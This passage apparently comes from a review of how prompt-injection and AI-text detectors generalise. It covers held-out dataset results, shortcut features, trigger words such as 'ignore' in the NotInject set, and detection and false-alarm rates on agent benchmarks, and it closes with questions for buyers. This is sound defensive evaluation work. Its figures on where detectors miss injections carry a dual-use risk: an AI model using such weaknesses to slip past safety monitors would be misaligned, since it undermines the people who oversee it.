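| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on the Enron emails, all of which are harmless. An operator screening office email would notice the increase immediately, but the AUC of 0.912 doesn't show it. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them don't mean much.

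To look for cues, Fomin split the activations into more interpretable features and checked how much of its weight each one kept when a dataset was left out:

retention = the lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means that a feature's weight doesn't depend on any single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cut-off: it is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

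Other causes are possible. "Malicious" covers several things in this collection, from requests for dangerous information to instructions hidden in documents, so holding out a dataset can remove most examples of one kind from training. The AUC for held-out datasets also pools scores from many separately trained classifiers. If their scores aren't on the same scale, the pooled AUC will be too low, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well.

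### Released detectors on unfamiliar inputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors of prompt injections on three benchmarks. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers, some with injections. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents that use tools such as calendars and shop databases, and the detector has to screen what each tool returns. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in a benchmark, then measured the share of injections it caught. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo outputs that each detector flagged at its default threshold.

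| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless outputs flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |

The rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order). False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks.

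PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of BIPIA's test attacks are among them, but the training and test attacks come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of documents. BIPIA is therefore a null context for PIGuard, and the agent benchmarks are cross-contexts. For 13 of the 15 detectors, the published information isn't enough to check which benchmarks are null contexts and which are cross-contexts.

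PIGuard's training data also include 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with these attacks and 55.8% of those with the other nine. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that look like its training inputs, whether or not it has seen the attack. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, because it was trained on documents and tool outputs and shares no known text with the agent benchmarks. However, the explanation rests on close checks of only two detectors.

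### Trigger words and false alarms

Words such as "ignore" are common in prompt injections and rare in ordinary prompts, so learning them helps a classifier tell the two apart. But attacks are often much rarer in real use than in the training data. As with "crowd gathered" in protest news, these words are then a weaker sign of their class, and a classifier that relies on them can raise many false alarms.

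In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a challenge set called NotInject to measure these false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people removed unsuitable words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three of the remaining words. A similar prompt in their paper is "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

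The table gives the share of prompts that each system flagged, calculated from the published accuracies.

| System | Ordinary harmless prompts | NotInject | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
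| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2 provides the clearest evidence of a trigger-word problem, since it flagged three times as many NotInject prompts as ordinary ones. PromptGuard and Deepset did worse on NotInject, but they also flagged most ordinary prompts, so trigger words are only part of their problem. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject, but it missed most attacks. Because NotInject contains only harmless prompts, a program that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. For the same reason, the set has no meaningful chance level, although Li and Liu compare ProtectAI v2's 57% accuracy with random guessing.

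A more direct test is to remove the trigger words and keep the rest of each prompt. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) does this with the NotInject prompts that have three trigger words and compares how often detectors flag them before and after the removal.

Li and Liu looked for spurious cues in their own detector, InjecGuard, by giving an early version every item in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noting which ones it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing these words, and Li and Liu retrained the detector with the new prompts included. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject prompts, from similar instructions, so NotInject is close to a null context for the retrained detector.

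Later results suggest that the improvement doesn't extend to all harmless text. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores on every input, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. One of these outputs confirmed a password update, which has nothing to do with words like "ignore".

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested the same remedy more systematically. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out prompts from its own collection, but flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security topics from other public sources. Adding hard harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts the researchers had written to similar guidelines, but many remained on the prompts from public sources.

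Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. None of the detectors Shire and Kim trained had both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. The best average false-positive rate was 22.6%, from a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so an ordinary user would see fewer false alarms. Shire and Kim attribute most of the effect to sentence structures that resemble injections, and a smaller part to the source of the prompts. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the harmless prompts in the original collection, so its style may be one of the cues.

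They also found that a change of subject can make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless prompts. On prompts about code, a DistilBERT detector caught only 43.5% of attacks. On legal prompts, a logistic regression caught attacks as well as before but flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts.

Newer systems seem to do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. Each group has 113 prompts, so Granite's higher figure is 12 prompts. The paper's own model flagged none. NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained newer systems on it or on similar prompts.

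### Detectors of AI-written text

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text on unfamiliar subjects and on text from unfamiliar language models. The detectors were trained on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT. The unfamiliar models were five open models with at most 13 billion parameters each.

RoBERTa had an AUC between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five language models on HC3 questions. On ELI5, a different collection of questions and answers, DeBERTa's AUC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, where 0.5 is chance. The new collection therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the new language models, but the result depends on the detector, since ELECTRA still scored between 0.910 and 0.968 on ELI5.

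Classifiers can still miss AI-written text from unfamiliar models. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on texts from models absent from their training data. One missed 23.3% of the texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.8% of those by DeepSeek V3.2, while the other missed about 3.5% of each. The paper concludes that the classifiers rely on style particular to their training data. The test set contained no human writing, so a classifier that labelled every text "AI-written" would have had a miss rate of 0%.

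The training domain also matters. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, found that training on questions and answers often carried over better than training on film reviews. *READER* (2026) reports that the accuracy of earlier trained detectors fell sharply when the domain or the language model changed. Its own detector did better, though this result needs independent confirmation.

These scores don't show whether detectors rely on topic, length or formatting. If the AI answers in a training set are longer than the human ones or contain more lists, a detector can use either difference, and it will still work on a new language model whose answers differ in the same way. A tester could check by cutting human and AI texts to equal lengths, removing the formatting, and having people and models write about the same subjects. If accuracy falls after only one of these changes, the detector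 was probably relying on the feature that change controlled for.

The tester should also hold out the domain and the language model together, because if only one is new, a detector can still benefit from having trained on the other. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) does this for 70 combinations of ten domains and seven model families.

### What to ask a supplier

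A buyer should first ask for the detector's score on each source when it was trained without any data from that source, along with the source's size and class proportions. An average isn't enough, because in Fomin's study easy harmless datasets with almost no gap made the overall result look better. If the supplier can't say what the detector was trained on, the buyer can't assume that any public benchmark was new to it.

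Buyers should also ask for the false-positive rate on each source at the threshold they will use. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, sets one threshold for an overall false-positive rate of 1%, then calculates the threshold each source would need for the same rate. If these thresholds differ widely, a single setting will raise too many false alarms on some sources and miss attacks on others.

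A low false-positive rate per text can still disrupt many tasks if each task involves many texts. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. At least one was flagged in 59.8% of the tasks, and an agent that stops at every flag would have failed all of those tasks.

The buyer also has to estimate how common the positive class will be. For a detector that catches 82.2% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, a million texts would give these results:

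| Attacks among the texts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82,200 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,220 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 822 | 9,990 | 8% |

Finally, the buyer should run the detector on their own harmless texts, using a large sample if the acceptable false-positive rate is low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, but even if those outputs were independent, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.9%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.1%, a buyer would need about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.
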